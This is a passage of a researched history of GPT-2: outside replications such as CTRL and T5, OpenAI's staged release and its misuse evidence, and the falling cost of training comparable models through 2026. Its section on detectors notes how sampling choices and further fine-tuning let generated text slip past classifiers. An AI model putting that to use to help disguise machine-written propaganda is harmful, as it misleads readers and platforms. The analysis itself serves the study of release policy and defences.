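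CTRL also chooses tokens differently from GPT-2. It nearly always takes the token with the highest score. Because this tends to make language models repeat themselves, CTRL first divides the score of any token it has already used by about 1.2. A repeated token with a score of 6.0 drops to 5.0, so CTRL would usually pick a new token with a score of 5.5 instead.

### How Salesforce trained it

CTRL has 1.63 billion parameters, about 5% more than the largest GPT-2, and Salesforce called it the largest language model yet released to the public. It is larger only because its vocabulary has roughly 250,000 tokens, five times as many as GPT-2's. Each token has a vector of 1,280 numbers, so these vectors account for about 320 million parameters, a fifth of the total. CTRL's 48 layers have about 1,321 million parameters, fewer than the 1,475 million in GPT-2's layers.

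The training text totaled 140 GB, three and a half times the size of WebText. It included Wikipedia in four languages, out-of-copyright books, news, Amazon reviews, posts from 45 Reddit communities, translated sentences, question-and-answer pairs, and pages the team gathered with the OpenWebText scraping code.

CTRL was trained on sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, compared with 1,024 for GPT-2. Keskar and colleagues thought CTRL's larger vocabulary made up for the shorter sequences, since each token covers more text. That seems optimistic, because GPT-2's tokens averaged about 4.8 bytes in NVIDIA's corpus. CTRL's tokens would have to average nearly 10 bytes, longer than most English words, for 512 of them to cover as much text as 1,024 of GPT-2's.

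Salesforce trained CTRL on 256 TPU v3 cores for about two weeks, the same as for Grover-Mega. The run had 800,000 updates of 1,024 sequences each. With 512-token sequences, that is about 420 billion tokens, also the same as Grover-Mega's total.

Like the Grover team and Leahy, the Salesforce researchers wanted an optimizer that stores less than Adam. They chose Adagrad, which keeps one extra number per parameter, the running total of its squared gradients. Adam keeps two, so Adagrad saves about 6.5 GB for a model of this size. Adagrad divides each step by the square root of the total, which makes the steps shrink during training, and the team did without a schedule for lowering the learning rate, a detail missing from OpenAI's recipe. Adafactor, which had worked for Grover-Mega, gave Salesforce mixed results. Within seven months, outsiders had found at least two workable ways around the memory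 problem.

Keskar and colleagues used sample texts to show what CTRL could do and did not report perplexity on WikiText-103 or accuracy on LAMBADA. CTRL is good evidence that another company could train a model of GPT-2's size, but the paper gives little evidence about whether the model predicted text as well as GPT-2 did.

### Salesforce's review before publication

Salesforce published several full-sized versions of CTRL together instead of in stages. Keskar and colleagues argued that openness and replicability are central to science, and that history shows self-imposed moratoriums to be a poor way of governing technologies with many uses. They asked experts at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil-society groups together, to review the release rather than relying on their own judgement. External members of Salesforce's ethics council also gave their views,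 according to the company's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*. The researchers held an exercise to imagine how people might misuse the model over the longer term.

The download page carried a code of conduct, which the team admitted had no legal force. It also asked users to email the team about what they were doing with CTRL. The team hoped to learn how people used the model, but anyone planning a spam campaign had no reason to write. Keskar and colleagues did not report what the reviewers had objected to or whether the review changed anything, so it is difficult to judge how much it constrained the decision.

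OpenAI was also working with the Partnership on publication norms, and Solaiman and colleagues counted the release of CTRL as an early trial of the process. The two companies took part in the same discussions but reached opposite conclusions about models of nearly the same size.

Salesforce's release of the weights allowed other researchers to compare CTRL with their own methods. *Plug and Play Language Models*, a December 2019 paper on a rival way to steer generation, made such a comparison and found matching control codes for five of its seven topics, but none for the military or space.

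### Google's T5 and a Chinese 1.5B model

In its November announcement, OpenAI acknowledged "larger language models released since August" but did not name them. CTRL is one, and Google's T5, from October, is probably another. T5 has up to 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-2. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) described it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* and released the weights, the code and the training text. However, Solaiman and colleagues discuss CTRL and OpenGPT-2 in their November report and do not cite T5, so OpenAI may have had other models in mind.

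T5 is not a replication of GPT-2, because it learned to fill in missing stretches of a passage rather than predict the next token. From "The mayor opened … on Monday", for example, it would have to produce "the new bridge". It has two stacks of layers, one that reads the whole input in both directions and one that writes the output. Raffel and colleagues then trained it further on specific tasks, with text as both input and output, so that "translate English to German: That is good." should produce "Das ist gut."

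The training text, C4, was about 750 GB of English from a single month of Common Crawl, nearly 19 times the size of WebText. To clean it, the team kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and dropped every page with a curly bracket, since such brackets usually come from computer code. According to *mT5* (2020), which describes a multilingual version, the T5 models trained on around a trillion tokens.

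Google released a T5 model with 11 billion parameters while OpenAI was still withholding the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which shows how much release practices differed among the large laboratories. The T5 release is little evidence about the danger OpenAI had described, because a spammer would have had to train T5 to write long texts before using it to produce fake articles.

Zhang (2019), in *GPT2-ML*, described a Chinese model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 100,000 updates on 256 TPU v3 cores. Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, which had also lent Leahy his chips, provided the cores, and Zhang credited Grover's code as a reference. Ecosyste.ms dates the code repository to 5 November 2019, the day OpenAI released its own 1.5B model. The weights may have followed later, but they were public by March 2020, when the Chinese programmer 苏 (2020), in *Now You Can Play with Chinese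 GPT2 Using Keras (GPT2_ML)*, praised the results of Zhang's demonstration. A later copy of the project's instructions lists two such models, the first trained on about 15 GB of Chinese text and the second on about 30 GB.

### Nine months of releases

The table lists OpenAI's four releases and the outside models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. It counts months from GPT-2's announcement on 14 February 2019.

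| Date in 2019 | Model | Parameters | Could anyone download the weights? | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | GPT-2 | 124M | yes | 0 |
| May | GPT-2 | 355M | yes | 3 |
| late May | Grover-Mega | 1.5B | from 17 September; researchers could apply from June | 3.5 |
| early June | Leahy's model | 1.5B | from November | 4 |
| 13 August | NVIDIA's model | 8.3B | no | 6 |
| August | GPT-2 | 774M | yes | 6 |
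| late August | OpenGPT-2 | 1.5B | yes | 6 |
| September | CTRL | 1.63B | yes | 7 |
| October | T5 (different design) | 11B | yes | 8 |
| 5 November | GPT-2 | 1.5B | yes | 9 |
| 5 November | GPT2-ML (Chinese) | 1.5B | by March 2020 | 9 |

Sources disagree about whether Leahy published his 1.5B model in early July 2019. The Chinese technology site QbitAI (2019) reported in August that he had. But he had decided against it in June, and OpenAI wrote in its post accompanying the 774M model that nobody had publicly released a 1.5B model. QbitAI may have relied on Leahy's earlier promise to publish on 1 July. His code repository offered a 1.5B model at some later date, which could mislead anyone who checks today.

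OpenAI's lead lasted about three and a half months, measured by when outsiders could train a model of this size, or about six months, measured by when the public could download one. For the last ten weeks before it released the 1.5B GPT-2 in November, OpenAI was withholding only its own version, since the public could already download another model of that size.

### What OpenAI knew about the copies

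In August, OpenAI said that no 1.5B model was public, but the Brown group released OpenGPT-2 within days. OpenAI had also spoken with "more than five groups" of replicators, which means at least six. By then, the Grover team, Leahy and NVIDIA had announced models of 1.5B parameters or more. Even if those three and the Brown group were all among the six, at least two other groups had not announced their models. Some of these models may have been as weak as Leahy's, but the table probably leaves out several that companies trained and kept private.

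OpenAI found these conversations awkward because they required people to talk candidly about unreleased systems, and it was often unclear whom to approach in an organisation. In November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they had been "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". This is compatible with the August count, since groups may be willing to discuss a finished model but not one they are still building. Before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories would publish similar systems, or how soon. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that laboratories need ways to exchange such information, because the effect of withholding a model depends on what others publish.

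They also wrote that "security through obscurity" would no longer work, because OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, so motivated people could replicate the results anyway. *OpenGPT-2* had made much the same objection in August. The argument depends on the model's recipe being largely public, so it does not show that a laboratory would fail to protect a model it had never described.

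### OpenAI's grounds for release

OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the full model in November. It had seen people use the smaller models for writing, programming and games, and it expected the largest to lead to more of this. Most of its other evidence was about harm.

#### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested fake news stories from three sizes of GPT-2. OpenAI generated 300 stories per model, all from the first sentence of a New York Times report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and similar stray text, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale of 1 to 10.

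| Model | Mean credibility score | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | |
| 774M | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 0.19 |

A score of 6.91 corresponds to an average rating of just under 3 out of 4 on each question. The gap between the two larger models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said the small gain made it more inclined to release the 1.5B model.

The test could easily have missed a real difference. Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become significant with more respondents, and the largest model produced more of the most convincing stories. Of its 200 readers, 19 gave top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. A propagandist who selects the best outputs would therefore benefit more from the largest model than the averages suggest. The models also generated all the stories from one sentence on one subject.

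Another weakness is that OpenAI compared each model with the one it had released before, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one. The 774M model had scored 0.65 points above its predecessor, and OpenAI had released it too. The 1.5B model scored 0.84 points above what the public had in May, more than four times the gain OpenAI relied on. By November, though, propagandists could already download the 774M model and OpenGPT-2, so releasing the 1.5B model probably added little risk.

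#### Whether programs could detect it

OpenAI trained RoBERTa to tell GPT-2's output from WebText, and the resulting detector recognised text from the 1.5B model with about 95% accuracy. Although RoBERTa is built to fill in missing words rather than write text, it did better than a GPT-2 model of the same size that OpenAI trained for the same job. This partly contradicts Grover's finding that a generator is the best detector of its own text. Both the Grover team and the Brown group had based their case for publishing on that finding.

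The detector's 95% accuracy depends on how the model chooses its words. One common method, top-k sampling, picks from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, here 40. A detector trained on such text caught 99% of other top-k text from the 1.5B model, but scored 50%, no better than guessing, when the model sampled from its whole vocabulary. A detector trained on nucleus-sampled text scored between 94% and 96% on text from all three sampling methods. Accuracy passed 90% only when the text reached about 70 words, longer than many social media posts.

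In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. At 95%, this detector made at least fifty times too many errors by that estimate. OpenAI wanted platforms to combine detection with human judgement and with metadata such as how fast an account posts. It also published the detector, while acknowledging that this would help people evade it.

#### Whether anyone had misused it

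OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had monitored public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation, and the people discussing it seemed to understand little about machine learning. The discussion died down by mid-May, which Solaiman and colleagues took as a sign that press coverage had caused it.

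This is decent evidence about amateurs but almost none about governments or organised criminals, who do not plan in public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The evidence is also limited because the public had only the smaller versions to misuse for most of the nine months.

One partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, a graduate school in California, reported contrary findings. Its researchers trained GPT-2 further on texts from four kinds of extremist, including manifestos by white-supremacist killers and speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. The models reproduced their sources' vocabulary and stance, and in a small test, Grover's detector missed most of their output. But the detector almost never flagged human writing, so the researchers thought a network would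 merit suspicion if even one or two per cent of its posts were flagged.

### Whether the delay helped

OpenAI defended the delay by saying that it gave researchers time to study the risks and everyone else time to adapt. The first claim holds up reasonably well. Cornell compared the three models before the largest was public, and the other partners could do similar work under legal agreements. Partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. But OpenAI negotiated each agreement separately, had only four partners, and concluded that no standard contract would fit everyone. It had said in August that the findings might change its plans, but none did. OpenAI offered no measurement of whether the public or the platforms had adapted.

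A further benefit might be the example it set, which persuaded some groups but not others. Hugging Face kept some of its models private, the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345M version of its text generator HAIM, and the Grover team released in stages. Leahy gave up his plan to publish partly for the sake of the norm. But among the groups in the table, the Brown group, Salesforce and Google all published at once, and NVIDIA never cited misuse as a reason for withholding its weights.

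Critics replied that the delay held up research on defences. The complaint is strongest for detection, because a researcher with only the small model would have built a much worse detector for the full model's text. In OpenAI's own tests, a detector trained on nucleus-sampled text from the 124M model scored 79% on such text from the 1.5B model, while one trained on the 1.5B model's text scored 96%.

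In May, OpenAI had published a collection of texts from all four models, including the two it was still withholding, so people building detectors could study the largest model's output without having its weights. But they could not vary the prompts or sampling methods, or train the model further on a new subject. Middlebury researchers found this further training very effective at evading detection. Until OpenGPT-2 appeared, the delay therefore slowed some research on defences, mainly work on adapted versions of a full-sized general model.

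Outsiders trained several models of this size within nine months, which partly supports the critics' other claim, that replication was too easy for secrecy to matter. But most of these models used hundreds of TPU cores or GPUs, which the amateurs in the forums OpenAI was watching could not get.

Solaiman and colleagues accepted that staged release mainly affects people with low or moderate skills and resources. A well-funded government could train its own model, and amateurs seemed unable to do much with the versions they already had. The delay could matter most for people in between, such as a programmer who could build a spam tool around a downloaded model but could not train one. It postponed their access to a full-sized model from February to August, and to OpenAI's until November, though nobody has shown that they were waiting for one.

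Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI staff who had talked with Leahy in June 2019, wrote about the decision five years later, when he worked at Anthropic, another AI laboratory. The programmer Willison (2024) quotes his essay in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark still thought that the harms people forecast from a good understanding of the technology would happen eventually. But he thought forecasters had "a poor record" of judging when, at what scale and how severely, and he saw this as a serious problem when people use imagined future risks to justify present policy.

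Clark's view fits the record of 2019 fairly well. OpenAI had correctly predicted that machines would write fake news that readers found credible, but by the time it released the full model, it had seen almost no sign of anyone using GPT-2 that way. Clark had supported government regulation of large training runs early on, but by 2024 he was urging caution because governments rarely give back powers. He still supported a more modest recommendation that OpenAI had made alongside GPT-2, that governments should systematically monitor how AI systems spread, how they affect society and how fast their abilities improve.

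## What it cost to train a model like GPT-2, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 could hold back only people who could not train a copy themselves, so its effect depended partly on the cost of training one. In 2019, the computing for one training run at GPT-2's full size was worth about $25,000 to $90,000, although several of the outsiders who trained such a model paid almost none of that. By January 2026, about $73 of rented computing was enough to train a model that narrowly beat GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. That model was smaller than GPT-2 and used newer methods, so the two costs are not directly comparable.

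### Estimates of OpenAI's own run

OpenAI did not publish what GPT-2 cost to train, so every figure is an outsider's estimate. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the deep learning teaching group fast.ai, published one the day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He started from GPT-2's predecessor, GPT, which OpenAI had trained on 8 GPUs in a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, and Howard assumed that OpenAI's faster software and longer training would cancel out, so he estimated that it needed 80 GPUs for a month. A server with 8 GPUs cost $7.34 an hour on Amazon's spot market, which sells spare capacity at a discount. Ten servers for a month came to about $50,000, and Howard thought trial and error might double it.

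Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was working at Tesla when GPT-2 came out, later used the hardware to estimate GPT-2's training cost at about $43,000. Willison (2026) quotes his calculation, which is based on 32 TPU v3 devices running for 168 hours at $8 per device-hour. Each device has eight cores, so this is the same number of cores that trained Grover-Mega, for half as long.

That halving is a reason for some doubt. Grover-Mega needed two weeks for its 800,000 updates. According to bkkaggle's *How I (almost) replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 (124M version)*, OpenAI also made 800,000 updates, with batches of the same size. Radford and colleagues do not give the number of updates. If OpenAI made that many in a week, its program ran twice as fast as Grover's on the same chips. Otherwise, OpenAI made fewer updates or took longer than a week.

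NVIDIA's 8.3B model, which took about 113,000 GPU-hours to train on 157 billion tokens, provides a rough check on Howard's estimate. Scaled by parameters and tokens, that implies about 57,000 GPU-hours on the same system for a 1.5B model trained for 800,000 updates, or 420 billion tokens. Howard's 80 GPUs for a month come to 57,600. The close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the guess, made from one blog post and one paper, was in the right range.

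### The outside runs and their prices

The table gives the hardware and stated price of each run alongside the two estimates for OpenAI.

| Run | Hardware | Duration | Stated price | What the price counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Howard's guess | 80 GPUs | a month | $50,000 | one run at spot prices |
| GPT-2, Karpathy's estimate | 256 TPU v3 cores | a week | $43,000 | one run at $8 per device-hour |
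| Grover-Mega | 256 TPU v3 cores | two weeks | $25,000 | computing for one run |
| Leahy's 1.5B model | 512 TPU v3 cores, lent by Google | about a week, with interruptions | €600–800 | gathering data, testing code and experiments, but not the pod |
| OpenGPT-2 | lent by Google, size not published | not published | $50,000 | cloud value of one run |
| CTRL | 256 TPU v3 cores | about two weeks | none | |
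| NVIDIA's 8.3B model | 512 V100s that NVIDIA owned | about 9 days | none | |

The hourly rate explains much of the spread. Grover-Mega used 32 devices for 336 hours, so $25,000 comes to $2.33 per device-hour, less than a third of Karpathy's $8. Google charged less for TPUs that it could take back at any time, and the Grover team may have paid that rate. At $8, the same run would have cost $86,000. CTRL's run was the same size, so its computing was worth between $25,000 and $86,000.

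NVIDIA's 113,000 GPU-hours would have cost about $104,000 at Howard's spot price of 92 cents per GPU-hour, or roughly $340,000 at Amazon's ordinary V100 price of about $3. NVIDIA paid neither price because it trained the model on its own supercomputer, but an outsider repeating the run would have paid roughly that much.

*OpenGPT-2* gives $50,000 as the estimated value of its cloud computing, distinct from the "much smaller intrinsic costs". The Brown group added that slower training methods would cost considerably less. An outsider could therefore pay less than the figures in the table, but only by taking months longer to train the model.

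Howard had proposed such a slow route in February, which was to buy 8 graphics cards and a machine to hold them for about $20,000, then train for 10 months. Anyone who started that week would have finished in December, a month after OpenAI released the full model. The cards he suggested, costing $500 to $1,300 each, were also too small, with 8 to 11 GB of memory, while the weights, gradients and Adam's averages of a 1.5B model take 25 GB. He suggested saving memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, but that does not reduce those 25 GB. The owner would have had to split the model among the cards, and NVIDIA did not publish its code for that until August.

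### What the price of one run leaves out

Each price in the table except Leahy's covers one successful run, but failed runs cost as much. NVIDIA first trained its 8.3B model on too little text and had to train it again on a larger corpus. Leahy's disappointing model nominally used as many core-hours as Grover-Mega.

Preparing the training data took more labour than money. Leahy's €600 to €800 paid for building his dataset as well as for testing, and his own work came to about 200 hours. At $50 an hour, a low rate for a machine-learning engineer, those hours were worth $10,000. After August 2019, newcomers could download the OpenWebText corpus and skip most of the gathering, but they still had to prepare it. When bkkaggle used it in 2020, extracting the files took about 7 hours on a slow disk and converting them to tokens took 8. Log files from the TPU pod also cost about $100, but bkkaggle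 still had most of Google's free cloud credits to cover this.

Salaries are the largest cost missing from the published figures. None of the prices includes pay for the two Brown students, the two professors they worked with, or Grover's team of researchers. The figures also apply only if anyone with the money could rent 256 cores wired together as one machine.

### What stopped people in 2019

Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud provided free computing for Leahy's model, OpenGPT-2 and Zhang's Chinese model. Leahy, writing as ConnorJL, said the programme asked him for no rigorous qualifications or applications. It twice gave him a full pod, one with 256 v2 cores and the other with 512 faster v3 cores. The v3 pod alone would have cost $25,000 a week at the Grover team's rate and $86,000 at Karpathy's.

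In 2020, the same programme lent 128 v3 cores for a week to bkkaggle, a 17-year-old without a high-school diploma, the day after bkkaggle emailed a request. The loan came to about 21,500 core-hours, a quarter of what Grover-Mega used. That was too little to train a 1.5B model, so bkkaggle copied the smallest GPT-2 instead.

Howard predicted that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2, and the Grover team needed three and a half. He was less accurate in predicting that small organisations without about $100,000 would be unable to do it, since students trained two of the earliest 1.5B models. He had mentioned that Google gave TPUs to research organisations and that Amazon gave startups up to $100,000 in credits, but Google's programme was also open to individuals.

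The table suggests that a company, a university department or a foreign government running a disinformation campaign could afford the $25,000 to $90,000. Howard thought such governments were the most serious threat. Individuals could not afford to train a model this way and depended on Google for free access to a pod, so a spammer could not have stayed anonymous to Google.

Replicators needed working settings as well as money. Leahy had a pod but lacked the settings, and the Brown students took theirs from Grover's code.

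### The price after 2023

Karpathy's series of short public programs for training GPT-2-style models gives the clearest record of how the price fell. According to the *nanoGPT* code repository, that program took about four days on 8 A100s to train the smallest GPT-2 design on OpenWebText. In May 2024, its successor, llm.c, trained the same design in 90 minutes on 8 A100s for $20, according to Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). The llm.c run used 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages.

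Later in 2024, Karpathy used llm.c to train the 1.5B design. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* reported that the run took a day on a server with 8 H100s, a newer NVIDIA chip, at $28 an hour. The $672 total is about 1/64 of the $43,000 that Karpathy later estimated for the original, because the server cost a ninth as much per hour and the run was seven times shorter.

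In October 2025, Karpathy released nanochat, a program that trains a small chatbot from start to finish. In *nanochat*, Willison put the price of a server with 8 H100s at around $24 an hour. Four hours of training, which cost about $100, produced a model that could hold a conversation, and twelve hours produced one that slightly outperformed GPT-2. Karpathy then started a "time to GPT-2" contest for the fastest run on such a server that beats GPT-2's 0.2565 on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

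The nanochat documentation lists a baseline of 3.04 hours on 29 January 2026, with a CORE score of 0.2585. By February the record was 2.76 hours. In March a change in training data cut it to 2.02 hours, with a score of 0.2571.

A separate contest, modded-nanoGPT, has driven down the cost of training the smallest GPT-2 design. Contributors use 8 H100s and race to reach an average loss of 3.28 nats per token on held-out FineWeb text, matching Karpathy's llm.c model. According to *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, entries in the main track may use at most 124 million active parameters.

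Contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 3 minutes by January 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and they reached 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. In May 2026, djdumpling (2026) reported a time of 81.2 seconds in *modded nanoGPT WR*. Backlist (2026), a site that ranks posts, listed a record of 77.34 seconds in June.

The table converts times into prices at $24 an hour where nobody stated one.

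| Date | Program | Computing | Price | What it matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 256 TPU v3 cores, 168 hours | $43,000 (estimate) | |
| May 2024 | llm.c | 8 A100s, 1.5 hours | $20 | size of the smallest GPT-2 |
| 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100s, 24 hours | $672 | size of the largest GPT-2 |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 8 H100s, 12 hours | $290 | slightly above GPT-2 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s, 3.04 hours | $73 | CORE score of the largest GPT-2 |
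| March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s, 2.02 hours | $48 | CORE score of the largest GPT-2 |
| June 2026 | modded-nanoGPT | 8 H100s, 77 seconds | $0.52 | average error of llm.c's 124M model |

Karpathy described the January result as a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. That is a fair measure of how much cheaper it became to reach a given CORE score. It overstates how much cheaper it became to train GPT-2 itself, since the training run for the last full-size GPT-2 model in the table cost $672.

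### Where the saving came from

The 600-fold fall in cost comes from using fewer arithmetic operations and paying less for each one. nanochat's January run took 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-2's run, at six operations per parameter per token, took about 3.9 × 10²¹ if OpenAI trained on 420 billion tokens, or about half that if it trained for only a week at Grover's speed. The newer run needed 45 to 90 times fewer operations, and each operation was 7 to 13 times cheaper. The split is rough, but methods and data clearly account for more of the fall than chips do.

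#### Cheaper operations

The January run averaged about 495 teraFLOPS per H100, 13 times the 39 that NVIDIA's own program got from a V100 in 2019. At $3 per GPU-hour, the H100 cost about as much as the V100 had at Amazon's ordinary price. Some of the gain came from software, since NVIDIA later raised the V100's speed to 62.4 teraFLOPS without changing the chip. The remaining factor of about 8 came from the chips, including their ability to compute with lower-precision numbers.

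Newer chips can shorten training without lowering its cost much. The speedrun's starting point took 45 minutes on 8 H100s, half the time llm.c took on 8 A100s, but at $24 an hour it cost $18, compared with $20 on the older chips.

Small software changes can matter as much as a cheaper server. In *RMSNorm*, a page that collects several of his posts, the programmer Thomas describes replacing a hand-written activation function with PyTorch's built-in version. Training sped up from 21,000 to 25,000 tokens a second on the same model and data.

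#### Fewer operations

Nanochat's January run was set to use 12 training tokens per parameter. Together with the operation count, this implies a model of at most 775 million parameters, half the size of GPT-2, trained on about 9 billion tokens. GPT-2 probably trained on 200 to 420 billion. Under the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, a fixed amount of computing gives the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter, and OpenAI seems to have used well over 100. Part of the saving therefore comes from using fewer tokens per parameter, which nobody in 2019 knew was more efficient.

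The number of training tokens strongly affects the cost. Karpathy estimated that training a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model with llm.c would cost about $2,000, a hundred times as much as the 124M model. The GPT-3 model is less than three times as large, but GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens, 30 times as many as the 124M model.

The rest comes from training methods and better text. The speedrun's rules fix the chips and the target, so its 35-fold drop in training time comes from changes to the network, the optimizer and the program. For example, contributors replaced Adam with the Muon optimizer and computed part of the network with 8-bit numbers. nanochat uses many of these ideas, so at least some of them also work on a larger model.

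In March 2026, nanochat's contributors cut training time by 27% by switching to NVIDIA's ClimbMix corpus. The resulting model beat GPT-2's CORE score by only 0.0006, which could be luck, so the true saving may be slightly smaller.

Two of the cheapest improvements came from changing settings that OpenAI had left out of its paper. Thomas (2026) reported that raising the learning rate and varying it during training helped his models more than anything else he tried, and that removing dropout also helped a lot. In 2020, bkkaggle had already found that raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 made training much faster. By then, OpenAI had published the learning rates for its GPT-3 models.

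*measuring the dark energy of ai progress* warns that the speedrun misses effects that appear only at larger scale and suffers from benchmark hacking, in which contributors tune their programs to one target. The records also leave out the cost of finding them. In April 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, credited four recent records to AI agents (METR, 2026). In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described two agents that made about 10,000 runs in a related contest over the optimizer. They used around 14,000 hours on H200 chips to reduce the number of updates from 2,990 to 2,930. At $3 an hour, that search would have cost $42,000, about as much as Karpathy's estimate for training GPT-2, though Prime Intellect used idle machines. The price of running a finished recipe is therefore a poor guide to the cost of developing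 it, and this was also true in 2019.

### Size, loss and behaviour

*gpt2-124m-fineweb* describes a 124M-parameter model trained for about $6 on one rented RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Its average error on held-out educational web pages was 3.08 nats per token, against roughly 3.29 for OpenAI's small GPT-2. It did about as well as OpenAI's model on HellaSwag and slightly better on two sets of science questions, but on LAMBADA it got 23.2% of the last words right, compared with 32.6% for OpenAI's.

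The training text may explain both results. The $6 model trained on the same kind of educational pages that the loss test used, which gave it an advantage there. Educational pages contain few stories, and LAMBADA's passages come from novels. But suzyahyah's copy of the smallest GPT-2, trained on OpenWebText, had also matched the original on HellaSwag and fallen short on LAMBADA, so the choice of corpus is probably not the only cause.

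#### Thomas's puzzle

Giles Thomas has tested the difference between loss and behaviour more thoroughly than the others who remade GPT-2. He trained models with GPT-2 small's design on 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb and measured their average error on held-back FineWeb text. He then trained each model further on part of Alpaca, a set of instructions with model-written answers, and stopped when its error on held-back examples began to rise. GPT-5.5 then marked the models' answers to new instructions out of 100.

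The table gives scores from one round of marking.

| Model | Parameters | Test loss (lower is better) | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's medium model | 355M | 3.231 | 42.91 |
| OpenAI's small model | 124M | 3.500 | 25.66 |
| Thomas, 6.4 billion tokens, one pass | 163M | 3.325 | 18.75 |
| Thomas, 3.2 billion tokens, two passes | 163M | 3.326 | 18.45 |
| Thomas, same design, 3.2 billion tokens, one pass | 163M | 3.419 | 17.53 |
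| Thomas, slightly different design, 3.2 billion tokens | 163M | 3.420 | 20.25 |
| Thomas, educational pages | 163M | 4.167 | 17.61 |

Four of these five models had a lower loss than OpenAI's small model, but all five followed instructions worse. The loss test favoured Thomas's models because it used text from his own corpus. He compared OpenAI's model to a runner who nearly wins a race in a forest where all the others train. His models were also larger, because he did not reuse the table of token vectors at the output as OpenAI had. The model trained on educational pages had a loss 0.75 nats higher than the model trained once on 3.2 billion tokens, but their instruction scores were almost equal.

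The judge marks all the models' answers to a question together, and its strictness varies from one run to the next, so Thomas treats differences of a point or two as noise. The gap has also depended on the test. Thomas (2026) reports in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l* that in an earlier round OpenAI's small model scored 16.66 and his best model 16.5. In his jointly marked rounds from July 2026 onwards, the gap has stayed at about five points or more.

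Thomas first found a fault in his test. His program was supposed to restore the weights from before the error began to rise, but it had saved only a pointer to the current weights, so it tested every model after one pass too many. When he fixed this and reran everything, some of his own models changed rank, but OpenAI's small model still scored 26.11 against 20.72 for his best.

Thomas considered the length of training the most plausible explanation. Assuming 800,000 updates, OpenAI went through WebText about 42 times, while Thomas's models had seen their text once. He trained two models for twice as long, one on new text and one on the same text again. Their losses fell to within 0.1 of that of OpenAI's medium model, which is more than twice as large. Their instruction scores rose by about a point, which was within the noise, and a second marking reversed their order. Thomas called the result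 inconclusive because even the longer runs were far short of 42 passes. Still, doubling the training clearly improved the loss but did little for behaviour.

Two results counted against dropout as an explanation. A model that Thomas had trained with dropout scored 16.73, against 20.25 for an otherwise identical model without it. He then noticed that he had been tuning OpenAI's models without dropout, although OpenAI had probably trained them with it, which might have put them at a disadvantage in his test. Adding dropout during tuning made most models worse, including OpenAI's, so he left it out from then on.

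Size does not explain the gap either. Thomas built a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token. It has 446 million parameters, 220 million of them active at a time, and took nearly eight days to train on a single RTX 3090. It had the lowest loss and the best instruction-following score of any of his models up to then, but both of OpenAI's models still followed instructions better.

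Thomas next considered the remaining explanation, the training text. His earlier results gave it some support, because the models trained on educational pages had followed instructions much better than their poor losses suggested. OpenAI built WebText from pages that Reddit users had voted for, and FineWeb has no such filter. Testing this directly would require training the same design on both datasets, but only OpenAI has the full WebText.

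## How long later frontier models took to reproduce, 2020 to 2026

Outsiders matched GPT-2's size in three and a half months, and the public could download a model of that size after six. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, came out in May 2020, and 23 months passed before a group that had set out to reproduce it published a model of the same size with similar scores. Since 2023, models with public weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of three or four months. That average counts any model of equal ability, whether or not its developers copied another model.

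### EleutherAI's attempt at GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which was three months old when GPT-3 came out. OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training settings but did not release the weights, the training code or the training text. It sold access to the model as an online service and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence, according to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*.

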